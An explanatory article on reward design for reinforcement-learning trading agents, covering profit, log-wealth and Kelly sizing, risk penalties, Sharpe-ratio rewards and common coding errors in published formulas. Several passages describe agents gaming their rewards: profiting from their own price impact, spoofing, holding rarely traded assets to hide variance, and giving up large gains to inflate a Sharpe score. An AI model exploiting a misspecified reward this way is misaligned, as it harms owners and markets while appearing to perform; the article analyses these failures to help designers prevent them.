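# Reward design for financial trading AI: long-term growth, risk limits and avoiding market manipulation

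## What a trading agent is rewarded for

A trading agent is a program that observes the market and chooses orders or portfolio weights on its own. Such programs are often built with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. A designer writes the formula for the reward, and choosing that formula is called reward design. Training then searches, without examples of correct trades, for whatever behaviour makes the long-run total reward as large as possible, which can include behaviour the designer never thought of. The formula therefore has to express how much growth the owner wants and how much risk the owner will accept, and it must not reward illegal trading.

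Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to finance since the mid-1990s, though most of the work is recent. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviewed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022, and only 27.5 per cent appeared before 2016.

### One step of the loop

The agent works in steps, which can last from a millisecond to a month depending on the job. At the start of each step, it observes the state of the market and its own account, such as prices, trading volumes, holdings and cash. It then picks an action. The market moves, the agent receives a reward and a new state, and the next step begins. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

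Training aims at the total reward over many steps and usually gives later rewards less weight. In the standard formula, which Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for investment managers, the agent maximises the expected value of a sum. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

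With daily steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 days away counts for 37 per cent of its size. A strategy that earns a little every day and takes its loss in a distant crisis therefore scores better than its undiscounted profits would justify.

The agent's action leads to a reward through a trade. Most exchanges match trades through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, and can wait in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once at the best prices available. The mid-price, halfway between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller asks, is the usual measure of what a share is worth at that moment.

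Suppose a portfolio of 100,000 holds 60,000 in cash and 400 shares at a mid-price of 100. The policy raises the share's weight from 40 to 60 per cent, so the agent has to buy 200 more. The highest buy order is at 99.95, while sellers offer 100 shares at 100.05 and another 100 at 100.15. The agent could place a limit order at 99.95 and risk that nobody sells to it, but it sends a market order, which takes both lots and costs 20,020. That is 20 more than the shares were worth at the mid-price, or 0.1 per cent of the trade. (Many simulators charge a flat rate instead; *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses 0.1 per cent as its baseline.) By the end of the step, the mid-price has risen to 102. The agent now holds 600 shares worth 61,200 and 39,980 in cash, for a total of 101,180.

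### Three ways to score the same trade

The simplest reward is profit, the new value minus the old one, which here is 1,180. The second is the percentage return, profit divided by the old value, which is 1.18 per cent. The third is the log-wealth reward, the natural logarithm of the new value divided by the old one, after costs, which is 0.01173. The return and the logarithm are nearly equal on one small step, but they differ more when the change is large, particularly when it is a loss.

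| Case | Profit | Percentage return | Log-wealth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade above: 100,000 becomes 101,180 | 1,180 | 1.18% | 0.01173 |
| The same trade with ten times the money | 11,800 | 1.18% | 0.01173 |
| Up by half, then down by half, rewards added: 100,000 becomes 150,000, then 75,000 | −25,000 | 0% | −0.288 |
| Total loss of 100,000 | −100,000 | −100% | minus infinity |

Without discounting, the profits of all steps add up to final wealth minus starting wealth, so an agent trained on profit maximises average final wealth. A gain of 1,000 counts the same whether the account holds 10,000 or ten million. Percentage returns remove the effect of account size, but their sum does not give the overall return. In the third row they sum to zero although a quarter of the money has gone. Log returns add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth, and they fall ever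 more steeply as losses approach the whole account. Because of that steepness, an agent rewarded for log wealth does best by risking the Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that maximises the long-run growth rate.

All three rewards have the same weakness: they depend on how the designer values the holdings. Just after the purchase, before any news, the two cheapest sell orders have gone from the book. If the next one stands at 100.25 and the highest buy order is still at 99.95, the mid-price is now 100.10, and the portfolio is worth 100,040 at that price. The agent has gained 40 by pushing up the price of shares it already held. The change in price that an agent's own trading causes is called price impact, and part of it fades while part of it lasts. A designer who values holdings at the mid-price unintentionally rewards the agent for this gain, which exists only on paper. If the agent sold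 all 600 shares, even at the full 99.95, it would end up with 99,950, a loss of 50.

### Three jobs, three kinds of reward

What counts as a good reward depends on the job, and trading agents mostly do one of three.

In portfolio management the agent divides a sum of money among assets. Its action is a list of weights that sum to 1, and the natural reward is some version of the portfolio's return after costs. Weights can be negative or greater than 1. Filos (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, gives the example of a weight of −0.5 in one asset and 1.5 in another: the investor borrows the first asset, sells it (a short sale), and puts the proceeds into the second. This is a form of leverage, which means holding positions larger than one's own funds, and it magnifies both gains and losses. If the first asset then rises by 10 per cent and the second falls by 10 per cent,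 the portfolio loses 20 per cent. The possible loss on a short sale has no upper bound, because a price can rise without limit. A return formula can also easily miss the costs of leverage. According to *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), many simulators leave out or under-model financing charges and the forced sale that follows when an account's own funds drop too low. An agent trained in such a simulator can hold its positions through a fall that would have closed its account in reality, and then be rewarded for the recovery.

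Execution is narrower. Somebody else has decided to sell, and the agent has to find a good way of doing it. Halperin and colleagues use the case of 100,000 shares to sell within an hour. The agent observes the shares and minutes remaining, the price and the order book, and chooses how many shares to sell now. Selling everything at once drives the price down, while waiting leaves the unsold shares exposed to whatever the market does next. Their example of a reward has a term for each danger:

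reward = price received − λ₁ × market impact − λ₂ × inventory risk

The designer sets the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. A large λ₂ makes the agent sell early, while at zero only the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. Another common reward is the negative of implementation shortfall, which is what the order would have fetched at the price when the decision was made, minus what it actually fetched. Neither reward depends on whether selling was a good idea, which is right for this job.

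A market maker posts limit orders to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices (the spread) when both are filled. With quotes at 99.95 and 100.05, buying one share and selling one earns 0.10. After a run of sellers, however, the market maker holds a stock of shares (its inventory) whose price may fall, and some of those sellers may have known that it would. A reward based only on profit rewards lucky speculation on inventory as much as earning the spread, so designers usually subtract a penalty for holding inventory. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty at each step in proportion to the absolute size of the agent's inventory. If the rate were 0.01 per share, holding 500 shares, long or short, would reduce the reward by 5 per step.

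The reward in the same paper also includes, at every step, the change in the mid-price value of the inventory. These additions cancel out over a whole episode, so they don't change which policy is best, but the agent learns faster because it gets feedback immediately instead of waiting for the final valuation. This technique, called potential-based shaping, goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. The inventory penalty does not cancel out, so it does change which policy is best. A reviewer reading a long reward formula should check whether each term changes the best policy.

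### What researchers have used

Pippas and colleagues found that most academic work uses profit-based rewards. Risk-adjusted measures come second, chiefly the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Smaller groups of papers use sparse rewards, which are zero at most steps, utility functions from economics, or weighted sums of several signals. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, likewise found that plain portfolio return is the most common reward in portfolio management. Some recent designs are more elaborate. The forex study mentioned above keeps its eleven reward components separate so that a reader can trace the effect of each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses a step-by-step version of the Sharpe ratio, on the grounds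 that professional managers already pursue risk-adjusted returns.

Two newer surveys cover the field. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on recent advances in reinforcement learning for intelligent investment decision-making*, compare reward structures across the three jobs and a fourth, the hedging of options. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, review articles from 2017 to 2025 and write the typical financial reward as a weighted sum:

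reward = a × return − b × risk − c × cost + d × compliance

The formula rightly includes compliance, but it doesn't specify how to compute it, and because compliance is only one term in a sum, a large enough return can outweigh it. The survey's statistical comparisons also rest on a synthetic dataset that imitates patterns in the literature, so the survey is more useful for learning what people have tried than for judging what works.

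The evidence on how much the choice of reward matters is weaker than the number of papers would suggest. Bai and colleagues compared studies by their percentage improvement in Sharpe ratio over the strongest conventional method, and found noticeably larger improvements with specially designed rewards than with plain returns. This finding would be a weak basis for a decision, because the percentage becomes very large when the conventional method does badly. In their own example, a rise from 0.012 to 0.087 counts as a 625 per cent improvement, though both ratios are poor. They do trim outliers, but researchers who propose a new reward also have more reason to publish when it wins. Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training agents on the same FTSE data, varying only the reward, and testing them on other stock indices. Profit-oriented rewards led to more aggressive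 trading and more variable results, while risk-aware and sparse rewards gave steadier policies and better control of drawdown, the fall of a portfolio from its highest value so far.

### What profit leaves out

Profit is a popular reward because the account shows it at every step, in the unit the owner cares about. There is no comparable figure for the risk of rare losses or for whether a trade is legal.

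Suppose a strategy earns 40 on an ordinary day and loses 60,000 on one day in a thousand. On average it loses about 20 a day. Yet a year of 250 trading days has a 78 per cent chance of containing no such loss, and an agent trained on such a year would see only gains. More data would reveal the average loss. But if the rare loss were 30,000, the strategy would gain about 10 a day on average, and a reward that counts only expected profit would favour it however much data the agent had. The owner of a 100,000 portfolio may well be unwilling to risk losing 30 per cent of it in a day for that gain. Halperin and colleagues call training on expected reward alone "often inadequate" for finance, especially when the reward is pure profit.

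Legality is even harder to judge, since it can depend on facts that no account statement contains. Spoofing, for instance, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled, often to give a false picture of supply or demand. A cancelled order adds nothing to profit directly, but if it moved the price in the agent's favour, it increases the profit on the agent's other trades and therefore the reward.

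This problem is an example of reward misspecification, in which the policy that scores highest under the reward as written is not the one the designer wants. It differs from a failure to learn, which more training or better data may fix. Under a misspecified reward, more training can make the agent's behavior worse because the agent becomes better at the wrong thing.

A simulator can hide this fault for a long time. Pippas and colleagues note that most studies assume the agent has minimal effect on the market, which is realistic for a small investor. Bai and colleagues found that most portfolio papers either assume zero slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) or do not discuss it. When a simulator replays historical prices regardless of what the agent does, the agent cannot learn to profit from moving prices, so a reward that counts only profit may look safe.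 In a market that reacts to the agent's orders, the same reward encourages the push that earned 40 in the example above.

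## Rewarding long-term growth

Expected profit is a poor target even for an agent too small to move prices. When the money stays invested, each step's gain or loss multiplies the current balance. The average balance across all possible outcomes can therefore keep growing while almost every account shrinks, because a few accounts with very large gains pull the average up.

### How much to stake on a good bet

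Suppose an agent starts with 100 and can repeatedly bet any share of its money on a coin that lands in its favour 55 per cent of the time. It gains the amount staked if it wins and loses that amount if it doesn't. Each unit staked gains 0.10 on average, so staking everything every time maximises expected wealth. After ten such bets, expected wealth is 259, but the agent has money left only if it won all ten, which happens about once in 395 attempts and leaves it with 102,400. With more bets, expected wealth keeps rising even though ruin becomes almost certain.

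If the agent instead stakes a fixed share f of whatever it has, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. In a long run of bets about 55 per cent are wins, so the average logarithmic growth per bet is

g(f) = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

| Stake | Expected gain per bet | Growth rate per bet | Median wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% | 4,263 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50% | 14,966 |
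| 20% | 2% | −0.01% | 87 |
| 100% | 10% | minus infinity | 0 |

An agent that stakes 20 per cent of its wealth on each bet has an expected wealth of about 40 billion after 1,000 bets, but about half the time it ends with less than it started with.

To find the stake with the fastest growth, set the slope of g to zero. That gives 0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f), and so f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. This is the Kelly fraction, after John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs and published the idea in 1956. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of language models on football betting, give the version for other odds. If a win pays r for each unit staked and has probability p, then

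f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Halving the Kelly stake in the coin example costs only a quarter of the growth, while doubling it costs all of it.

### From coins to shares

A share has many possible returns instead of two, but over short steps a simple approximation covers them. For a small return x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Let μ be the expected yearly return of the share above the return on cash, and let σ be its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. An agent that keeps f times its wealth in the share then outgrows cash by

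fμ − f²σ²/2

a year. The gain rises in proportion to the position and the cost of volatility rises with its square, so beyond some size a bigger position slows growth. The best size is f* = μ/σ², excess return divided by variance. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this the Merton rule and shows that it approximates the Kelly fraction when the edge is small. In the coin example it gives 0.101, very near the exact 0.10.

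If the excess return is 6 per cent and the volatility is 20 per cent, the formula gives 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, so the agent invests all its money and borrows half as much again. Its wealth outgrows cash by 4.5 per cent a year. If the true excess return is 3 per cent but the agent still assumes 6, it takes a position of 1.5 when the right one is 0.75. That position earns 4.5 per cent a year above cash and loses 4.5 per cent to volatility, so the agent's wealth grows no faster than cash.

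A mistake of that size is common. With 25 years of data and a volatility of 20 per cent, the standard error of the average return is 20/√25, or 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take nearly 180 years of data. Daily or hourly prices improve the estimate of volatility but do little for the estimate of the average return, because its precision depends on how many years the data span.

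A trading agent may never estimate μ explicitly, but it learns how large its positions should be from the same short history, so the error still affects its policy. Training probably makes the error worse, because the search passes through very many policies and the one that scores best on the training data will usually have been lucky on that data. Its apparent edge will be too large, so an agent with a log-wealth reward will bet too much, as an investor with an optimistic forecast would.

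Grady and colleagues express the cost of wrong beliefs in a formula. At fair odds, the growth rate of an agent that bets according to its beliefs is

growth = D(truth, market) − D(truth, agent)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The agent's wealth grows only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the market's odds. In the coin example the odds imply 50 per cent and the truth is 55. An agent that believes 60 stakes 20 per cent, and its growth is slightly negative, because by this measure 60 is a little further from 55 than 50 is. It would take about 400 tosses to tell 55 from 60 with reasonable confidence.

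KellyBench's results fit this picture. Grady and colleagues gave language models historical data and a bankroll, and told them to maximise its long-term growth by betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several went broke in some runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent on average, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 per cent makes this market hard to beat. The rules required at least one bet on every matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model without an edge, for which the Kelly fraction is zero, could have kept nearly all its money. The researchers found that the models made little allowance for errors in their estimates, so telling an agent to pursue growth evidently doesn't teach it how much to trust its forecasts.

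### Staking less than the formula

Most practitioners who use the Kelly fraction stake only part of it, a strategy called fractional Kelly. An agent that stakes a share c of the full Kelly amount keeps 2c − c² of the growth. At half Kelly, the agent keeps three quarters of the growth with half the volatility.

The reduction in risk is larger than these figures suggest. Suppose that prices move continuously and the agent knows μ and σ exactly. The chance that its wealth, measured against cash, ever falls to a share x of its starting value is then

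x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of ever losing half its money. At half Kelly the exponent is 3 and the chance is 1 in 8. At a quarter of Kelly the chance is 1 in 128, and at double Kelly the agent is certain to lose half its money eventually. These chances don't depend on how good the investment is, because a better investment also leads to a larger Kelly position.

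When the agent has to estimate μ, half Kelly can even give faster growth than full Kelly. The share in the earlier example has a true excess return of 6 per cent, and the agent's estimate of it has a standard error of 4 points. Full Kelly would add 4.5 per cent a year with perfect knowledge, but errors in the estimate reduce that by 2 points on average, to 2.5 per cent. Half Kelly would add about 3.4 per cent, and the same errors reduce that by only half a point, to 2.9 per cent. Bill Benter, who made computer-based bets on Hong Kong horse races, used fractional Kelly to reduce his sensitivity to such errors, according to Grady and colleagues. He also limited his stakes because his own bets moved the odds.

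Real prices also jump, which the continuous formula ignores. If an agent holds a position of 1.5 times its wealth and the price falls by two thirds before the agent can trade, it loses all its wealth, however favourable the estimates were. This is one reason for a separate cap on leverage.

A designer who wants half Kelly can let the agent choose its positions and then halve them, leaving the rest in cash. Multiplying the reward by one half does not have this effect, because it changes every policy's score in the same proportion and the best policy stays the same. *When News Gets Old* (2026), in which an agent picks one of a list of stock portfolios every week, multiplies its log-wealth reward by a constant κ. Such a constant can make training more stable, but it does not make the best policy more cautious.

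### Log wealth as a reward

The log-wealth reward pays an agent for growth because the intermediate values cancel when the steps are added up. With V for the value of the whole account after costs:

ln(V₁/V₀) + ln(V₂/V₁) + … + ln(V_T/V_{T−1}) = ln(V_T/V₀)

KellyBench uses this reward after each matchday. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (2017), an influential early design, divides the total by the number of steps to compare episodes of different lengths.

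Discounting breaks the sum. With a discount factor γ below 1, the wealth at intermediate dates no longer cancels, and the total becomes

γ^(T−1) ln V_T − ln V₀ + (1 − γ)(ln V₁ + γ ln V₂ + … + γ^(T−2) ln V_{T−1})

The agent therefore earns reward for high wealth early on as well as at the end. *When News Gets Old*, *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) and Filos all discount a log-wealth reward in this way.

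The discount factor makes no difference in a market where trading is free and returns are independent from one step to the next, because the agent does best by maximising the expected log return of each step separately. A single set of portfolio weights is then optimal at every step, as *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) explains. The paper goes on to extend the Kelly criterion to dependent returns, using a repeating cycle of portfolios.

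Trading costs change this, because the agent pays them now and collects the benefit later. Suppose changing the portfolio costs 0.01 of log wealth today and adds 0.00015 a day for the next 100 days, a net gain of 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the discounted benefit is only 0.0094, less than the cost, so the agent learns to refuse a trade that would make its owner richer. The simplest remedy is to use fixed-length episodes with γ = 1. If the training method needs some discounting, the designer should at least choose between trained agents by their undiscounted log wealth.

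A reward's effect also depends on which actions the agent can take. In both of the 2026 designs just mentioned, the agent is always fully invested in stocks, so it can neither hold cash nor borrow. A log-wealth reward will still influence which stocks it picks, but no reward can make it reduce its total exposure when the market looks unattractive. The same restriction also protects it from taking the leveraged position of 1.5 in the earlier example.

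The logarithm's most useful property, that its value at zero wealth is minus infinity, also makes training difficult. An agent that fully accounts for ruin will never risk it, but a single bankrupt trial during training produces a reward of minus infinity, which no learning algorithm can use. The obvious fix is to set a minimum reward, but this can encourage excessive risk. Suppose the minimum is −1, which corresponds to losing 63 per cent of the account. On the last bet of an episode, with a 65 per cent chance of winning at even money, staking everything scores 0.10 on average, while the Kelly stake of 30 per cent scores 0.046, so the agent learns to bet the whole account. *Avalon-M1* (2026) proposes a gentler method. It takes each trial's advantage, meaning how far its log return lies above or below the average of its group, and compresses the negative values so that they stay bounded but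 keep their order. Larger losses still score worse, but the difference in score is smaller than the difference in log wealth.

### Errors in the formula

The logarithm has to apply to the return of the whole portfolio. It is easy to write code that takes the log return of each asset and then averages these with the portfolio weights:

right: ln(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …)

wrong: w₁ ln y₁ + w₂ ln y₂ + …

Here y is an asset's new price divided by its old one, and w is its weight. Suppose half the money is in cash and half is in an asset that doubles or halves with equal chance. The wrong formula gives half of ln 2 when the asset doubles and minus half of ln 2 when it halves, so the average reward is zero. But the account actually rises by 50 per cent or falls by 25 per cent. The average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.75 is 0.059, so the account grows by about 6 per cent a step over the long run. Half is the Kelly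 fraction for this asset, but the wrong formula gives every weight an average reward of zero, so an agent trained on it has no reason to choose half.

The wrong formula doesn't reward diversification. If the agent splits its money between two independent assets of this kind, true growth rises to 0.112 a step, but the coded reward stays at zero. Trading costs aside, an agent that can't sell short maximises the coded reward by putting everything into the asset with the highest average log return, because the reward is a weighted average.

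*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Huang, Zhou and Song, 2020) gives this formula for an agent that trades Chinese stocks. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2024), by the same researchers, uses it again to calculate a reward based on the Sharpe ratio. With daily data the error is small at each step. But for a portfolio half in cash and half in a stock that moves 2 per cent on a typical day, the formula understates growth by about 1.3 percentage points a year, which is enough to affect which of two similar policies ranks higher.

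Short positions reverse the direction of the error. If an agent sells short an amount equal to its whole account and the price changes by a fraction x, its log wealth changes by ln(1 − x) before borrowing fees. Some published agents instead receive a reward of −ln(1 + x), the negative of the asset's log return.

| Change in price | True change in log wealth | Minus the asset's log return |
|---|---|---|
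| Falls by 50% | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| Falls by 10% | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| Rises by 10% | −0.105 | −0.095 |
| Rises by 50% | −0.693 | −0.405 |
| Doubles | minus infinity | −0.693 |

The coded reward is too high in every row. If the price rises or falls by 10 per cent with equal chance, the short position loses an average of 0.005 of log wealth per step, but the agent receives an average reward of +0.005. This reward is larger for more volatile assets, even when the agent cannot predict the price's direction. If the price doubles, the short position wipes out the account, but the agent's penalty is no larger than the reward it would receive if the price halved.

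Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective reward generalization*, incorrectly use minus the log return for short positions in single assets, including three cryptocurrency pairs, where large moves are common. Huang and colleagues' 2020 agent makes the same mistake by multiplying log returns by negative weights, although they criticise other researchers for weighting short positions in a way that exaggerates returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) correctly adds up the returns of all long and short positions before taking the logarithm of 1 plus the total.

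Filos's thesis contains both versions. It gives the right formula, with trading costs, when it sets up the problem, but the chapter on market data defines the log return asset by asset and says this reward accounts only for profit, not risk. That isn't true of the log of the whole portfolio's return, which penalizes the agent by half the variance. His best agent gained 291 per cent on S&P 500 stocks with the log reward and 382 per cent with a reward based on the Sharpe ratio. This is weak evidence against rewarding growth, because it comes from one historical test and the thesis leaves it unclear which formula the agent was trained on.

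One test catches all of these errors. After a trading episode, the designer calculates the account's final value from its cash and holdings, independently of the rewards, then compares the log of final over starting value with the undiscounted sum of the rewards. If the two differ, the reward isn't log wealth. Some designers intend this. The basic reward in *GIFT* (2026), for example, is the portfolio's simple return minus a charge for turnover. With small steps and no borrowing, this may lead to similar behaviour, but it ignores how volatility reduces long-term growth, so it favours the assets with the highest expected return.

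### Should an owner want maximum growth?

Even a correct log-wealth reward makes a choice on the owner's behalf, and mathematicians and economists have argued about that choice for decades.

The case for rewarding long-term growth is strong. Kelly showed that maximising expected log wealth also maximises the long-run growth rate. In the early 1960s the mathematician Leo Breiman proved that a log-optimal investor almost surely ends up ahead of anyone with an essentially different strategy, and reaches a distant wealth target in the shortest expected time. The theory also has some practical record, since Ed Thorp applied it first to blackjack and then to a hedge fund that traded mispriced warrants and convertible bonds.

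In the coin example, an agent that stakes 10 per cent has about a 79 per cent chance of being ahead of one that stakes 5 per cent after 1,000 bets, and about a 99 per cent chance after 10,000.

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but denied that they settle what an investor should do. Being ahead in 99 per cent of cases isn't enough for someone who cares a great deal about the other 1 per cent. After 1,000 bets, about 3 per cent of agents have won 520 times or fewer. With exactly 520 wins, an agent that staked 10 per cent has 36 left of its original 100, while one that staked 5 per cent has 212. An owner may reasonably prefer the smaller stake, even over a longer horizon.

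Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. A common family is

U(W) = W^(1−a) / (1 − a)

where a larger a means more aversion to risk, and the limit a = 1 gives the logarithm. In the continuous model the best position is the Kelly fraction divided by a. An owner with a = 2 therefore wants half Kelly even when nobody has to estimate anything, and in the coin example that owner stakes 5.0 per cent. The position doesn't depend on how many years remain. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, which is otherwise favourable to the criterion, concedes in a footnote that it isn't optimal for all investors, even in the long run.

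Ole Peters, a physicist, reopened the argument in *Nature Physics* in 2019 by claiming that economics wrongly averages across people instead of over time. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over many people at one moment. Compounding wealth is not ergodic. In Peters's standard example, a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. The average over many players rises by 5 per cent a round, but one head and one tail turn 100 into 90, so almost every player who keeps going ends up with next to nothing. Changes in log wealth are ergodic in this game, and Peters concludes that a person should maximise the growth rate of wealth over time and that no utility function is needed to describe attitudes to risk.

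Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang gave the economists' reply in the same journal in 2020, arguing that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks outcomes by how much a person values them, and it applies just as well to a choice made once. Where wealth compounds, Peters's rule recommends the same choices as logarithmic utility, which economists already had. Peters's rule also has trouble explaining why two people who face the same gamble may want different stakes.

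The economists have the stronger theoretical argument, but Peters's warning is useful to anyone who trains an agent. Reinforcement learning maximises an average over many simulated episodes, while the owner will live through only one. If the reward is profit, a few episodes with very large gains can outweigh all the ordinary ones. A log-wealth reward largely prevents this, and a designer can use it for that reason without believing that every owner should maximise growth.

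Samuelson's objection means someone has to ask the owner how much risk is acceptable. The answer isn't hard to put into the reward. If the reward at each step is the change in U(W), the rewards add up to final utility minus starting utility, just as they do with log wealth. For other values of a, though, the reward for a given percentage return depends on the agent's current wealth. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents for a wider class of preferences, in which a position's value today depends on its risk-adjusted value tomorrow.

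The Kelly argument applies to everything the owner has at risk, so the designer also has to know whose wealth is compounding. Suppose a fund with 10 million gives an agent an account of 100,000 and offers it the coin bet once. A log-wealth reward on the account makes the agent stake 10,000 and gives an infinite penalty for losing the account, although that loss would cost the fund only 1 per cent. The Kelly stake for the whole fund would be a million, so on this bet alone the fund would do better if the agent staked its whole account. But if the fund runs a hundred such agents and they all learn to make the same bet, staking their whole accounts would put everything the fund owns on that bet.

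## Adjusting the reward for risk

The log-wealth reward discourages risk only as much as an owner with logarithmic utility would want. For owners who want less risk, designers usually subtract a measure of risk from the return or divide the return by it. These measures summarise past returns, and an agent can often lower the measured risk without making the owner's money any safer.

### Variance penalties

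Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 weighs average return against variance, the square of the standard deviation. As a step reward, this becomes

reward = R − (λ/2)(R − m)²

where R is the return in the step, m is the average return and λ is a weight that the designer sets. Nobody knows m until the episode ends, but over short steps it is so small that the designer can leave it out and square R itself. A weight of 1 then gives almost exactly the log-wealth reward, since ln(1 + R) is close to R − R²/2. Larger weights correspond to power utility with a = λ, and the best position is μ/(λσ²). For a share with an excess return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, λ = 3 makes the agent invest half its wealth.

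The correspondence fails for large returns, because large gains raise the variance as much as large losses do. Suppose the agent is offered a free ticket that has a 1 per cent chance of doubling its account and otherwise does nothing. The average return is 1 per cent, but with λ = 4 the variance penalty is almost 2 per cent, so the agent refuses the ticket even though it cannot lose money. An agent can also lower its measured variance by holding assets that trade so rarely that their recorded prices hardly move.

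### Turning the Sharpe ratio into step rewards

The Sharpe ratio needs no λ, but it doesn't determine how large positions should be. Doubling a position doubles both the average excess return and its standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same.

The Sharpe ratio also doesn't split into independent rewards for each step. Suppose an agent's monthly excess returns alternate between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent in its first year, for a monthly ratio of 2, and between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent in its second, for a ratio of 10. Over both years the average is 3 per cent and the standard deviation 2.06, so the ratio is only 1.46. If the agent had repeated its first-year returns in the second year, it would have earned less, but its ratio would have stayed at 2.

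The effect of each return on the ratio therefore depends on all the other returns, and so does the best action. For example, an agent might trade a share whose monthly excess return averages 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and receive its two-year Sharpe ratio as a reward. If a lucky first year averages 3 per cent a month, the agent does best to cut its position to about 44 per cent of its former size, which gives the good year more influence on the ratio. If a poor first year averages 0.5 per cent a month, it does best to nearly double the position, even though the share's prospects are the same in both cases.

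Some published designs do not account for this difficulty. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (Théate and Ernst, 2020) names the Sharpe ratio as its goal but defines the best policy as the one that maximises a discounted sum of step rewards, which is a different objective.

Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, offered a solution in the late 1990s, the differential Sharpe ratio. It rewards each return by how much it changes a running estimate of the ratio. The estimate uses two moving averages, A for returns and B for squared returns. After each new return R they become

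new A = A + η(R − A)

new B = B + η(R² − B)

where η is a small number such as 0.01 that sets how quickly old returns lose influence. The estimated Sharpe ratio is S = A/σ, with σ² = B − A². To see how the new return changes S, differentiate with respect to η and set η to zero:

D = (R − A)/σ − A[(R² − B) − 2A(R − A)] / (2σ³)

Putting everything over one denominator gives the usual form:

D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

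Each step changes S by approximately ηD, so without discounting the rewards add up to roughly the total change in S divided by η. A shorter way to write the same reward uses z = (R − A)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the return exceeds its average:

D = z − ½S(z² − 1)

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* prints this reward as z − ½Sz², without the final +½S. The missing term depends on earlier returns, though not on the latest one. Once the moving averages have settled, z averages 0 and z² averages 1, so the full reward averages 0 and the shortened one averages −½S. In a long episode with little discounting, a steady policy with a better Sharpe ratio therefore gets a lower total from the shortened reward.

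Even the correct formula has an odd effect on large gains. Suppose A is 1 per cent a month and σ is 2 per cent, so S = 0.5.

| Return in the month | z | Reward D |
|---|---|---|
| −3% | −2 | −2.75 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 9% | 4 | 0.25 |

The reward is highest at a return of B/A, here 5 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent scores no better than an average month. An agent can improve its score by giving up its largest gains in exchange for a steady fee, for example by selling call options, which entitle the buyer to any rise in price above a set level. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows that the option-like strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios cut off large gains and accept a greater chance of large losses.

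Moody and Saffell tested their reward on agents that chose between the S&P 500 index and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994. They retrained the agents every year on the previous 20 years of monthly data and charged 0.5 per cent per trade. Trading by majority vote, 30 agents achieved an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the index, largely because they avoided the losses of 1974 and 1987. Agents trained with Q-learning instead reached 0.63. But the experiment had no agent trained on profit or log wealth, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

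### Penalties for losses and drawdowns

An obvious way to stop punishing gains is to count only losses. Downside deviation replaces the standard deviation with

√(average of max(0, −R)²)

and dividing the average excess return by it gives the Sortino ratio. Steinmeister (2019) used a step-by-step version, the differential downside deviation ratio, alongside the differential Sharpe ratio and plain returns. An agent with a downside reward has no reason to give up large gains, but it still benefits from replacing frequent small losses with a rare large one. If the rare loss is missing from the training data, the agent's downside deviation may be close to zero.

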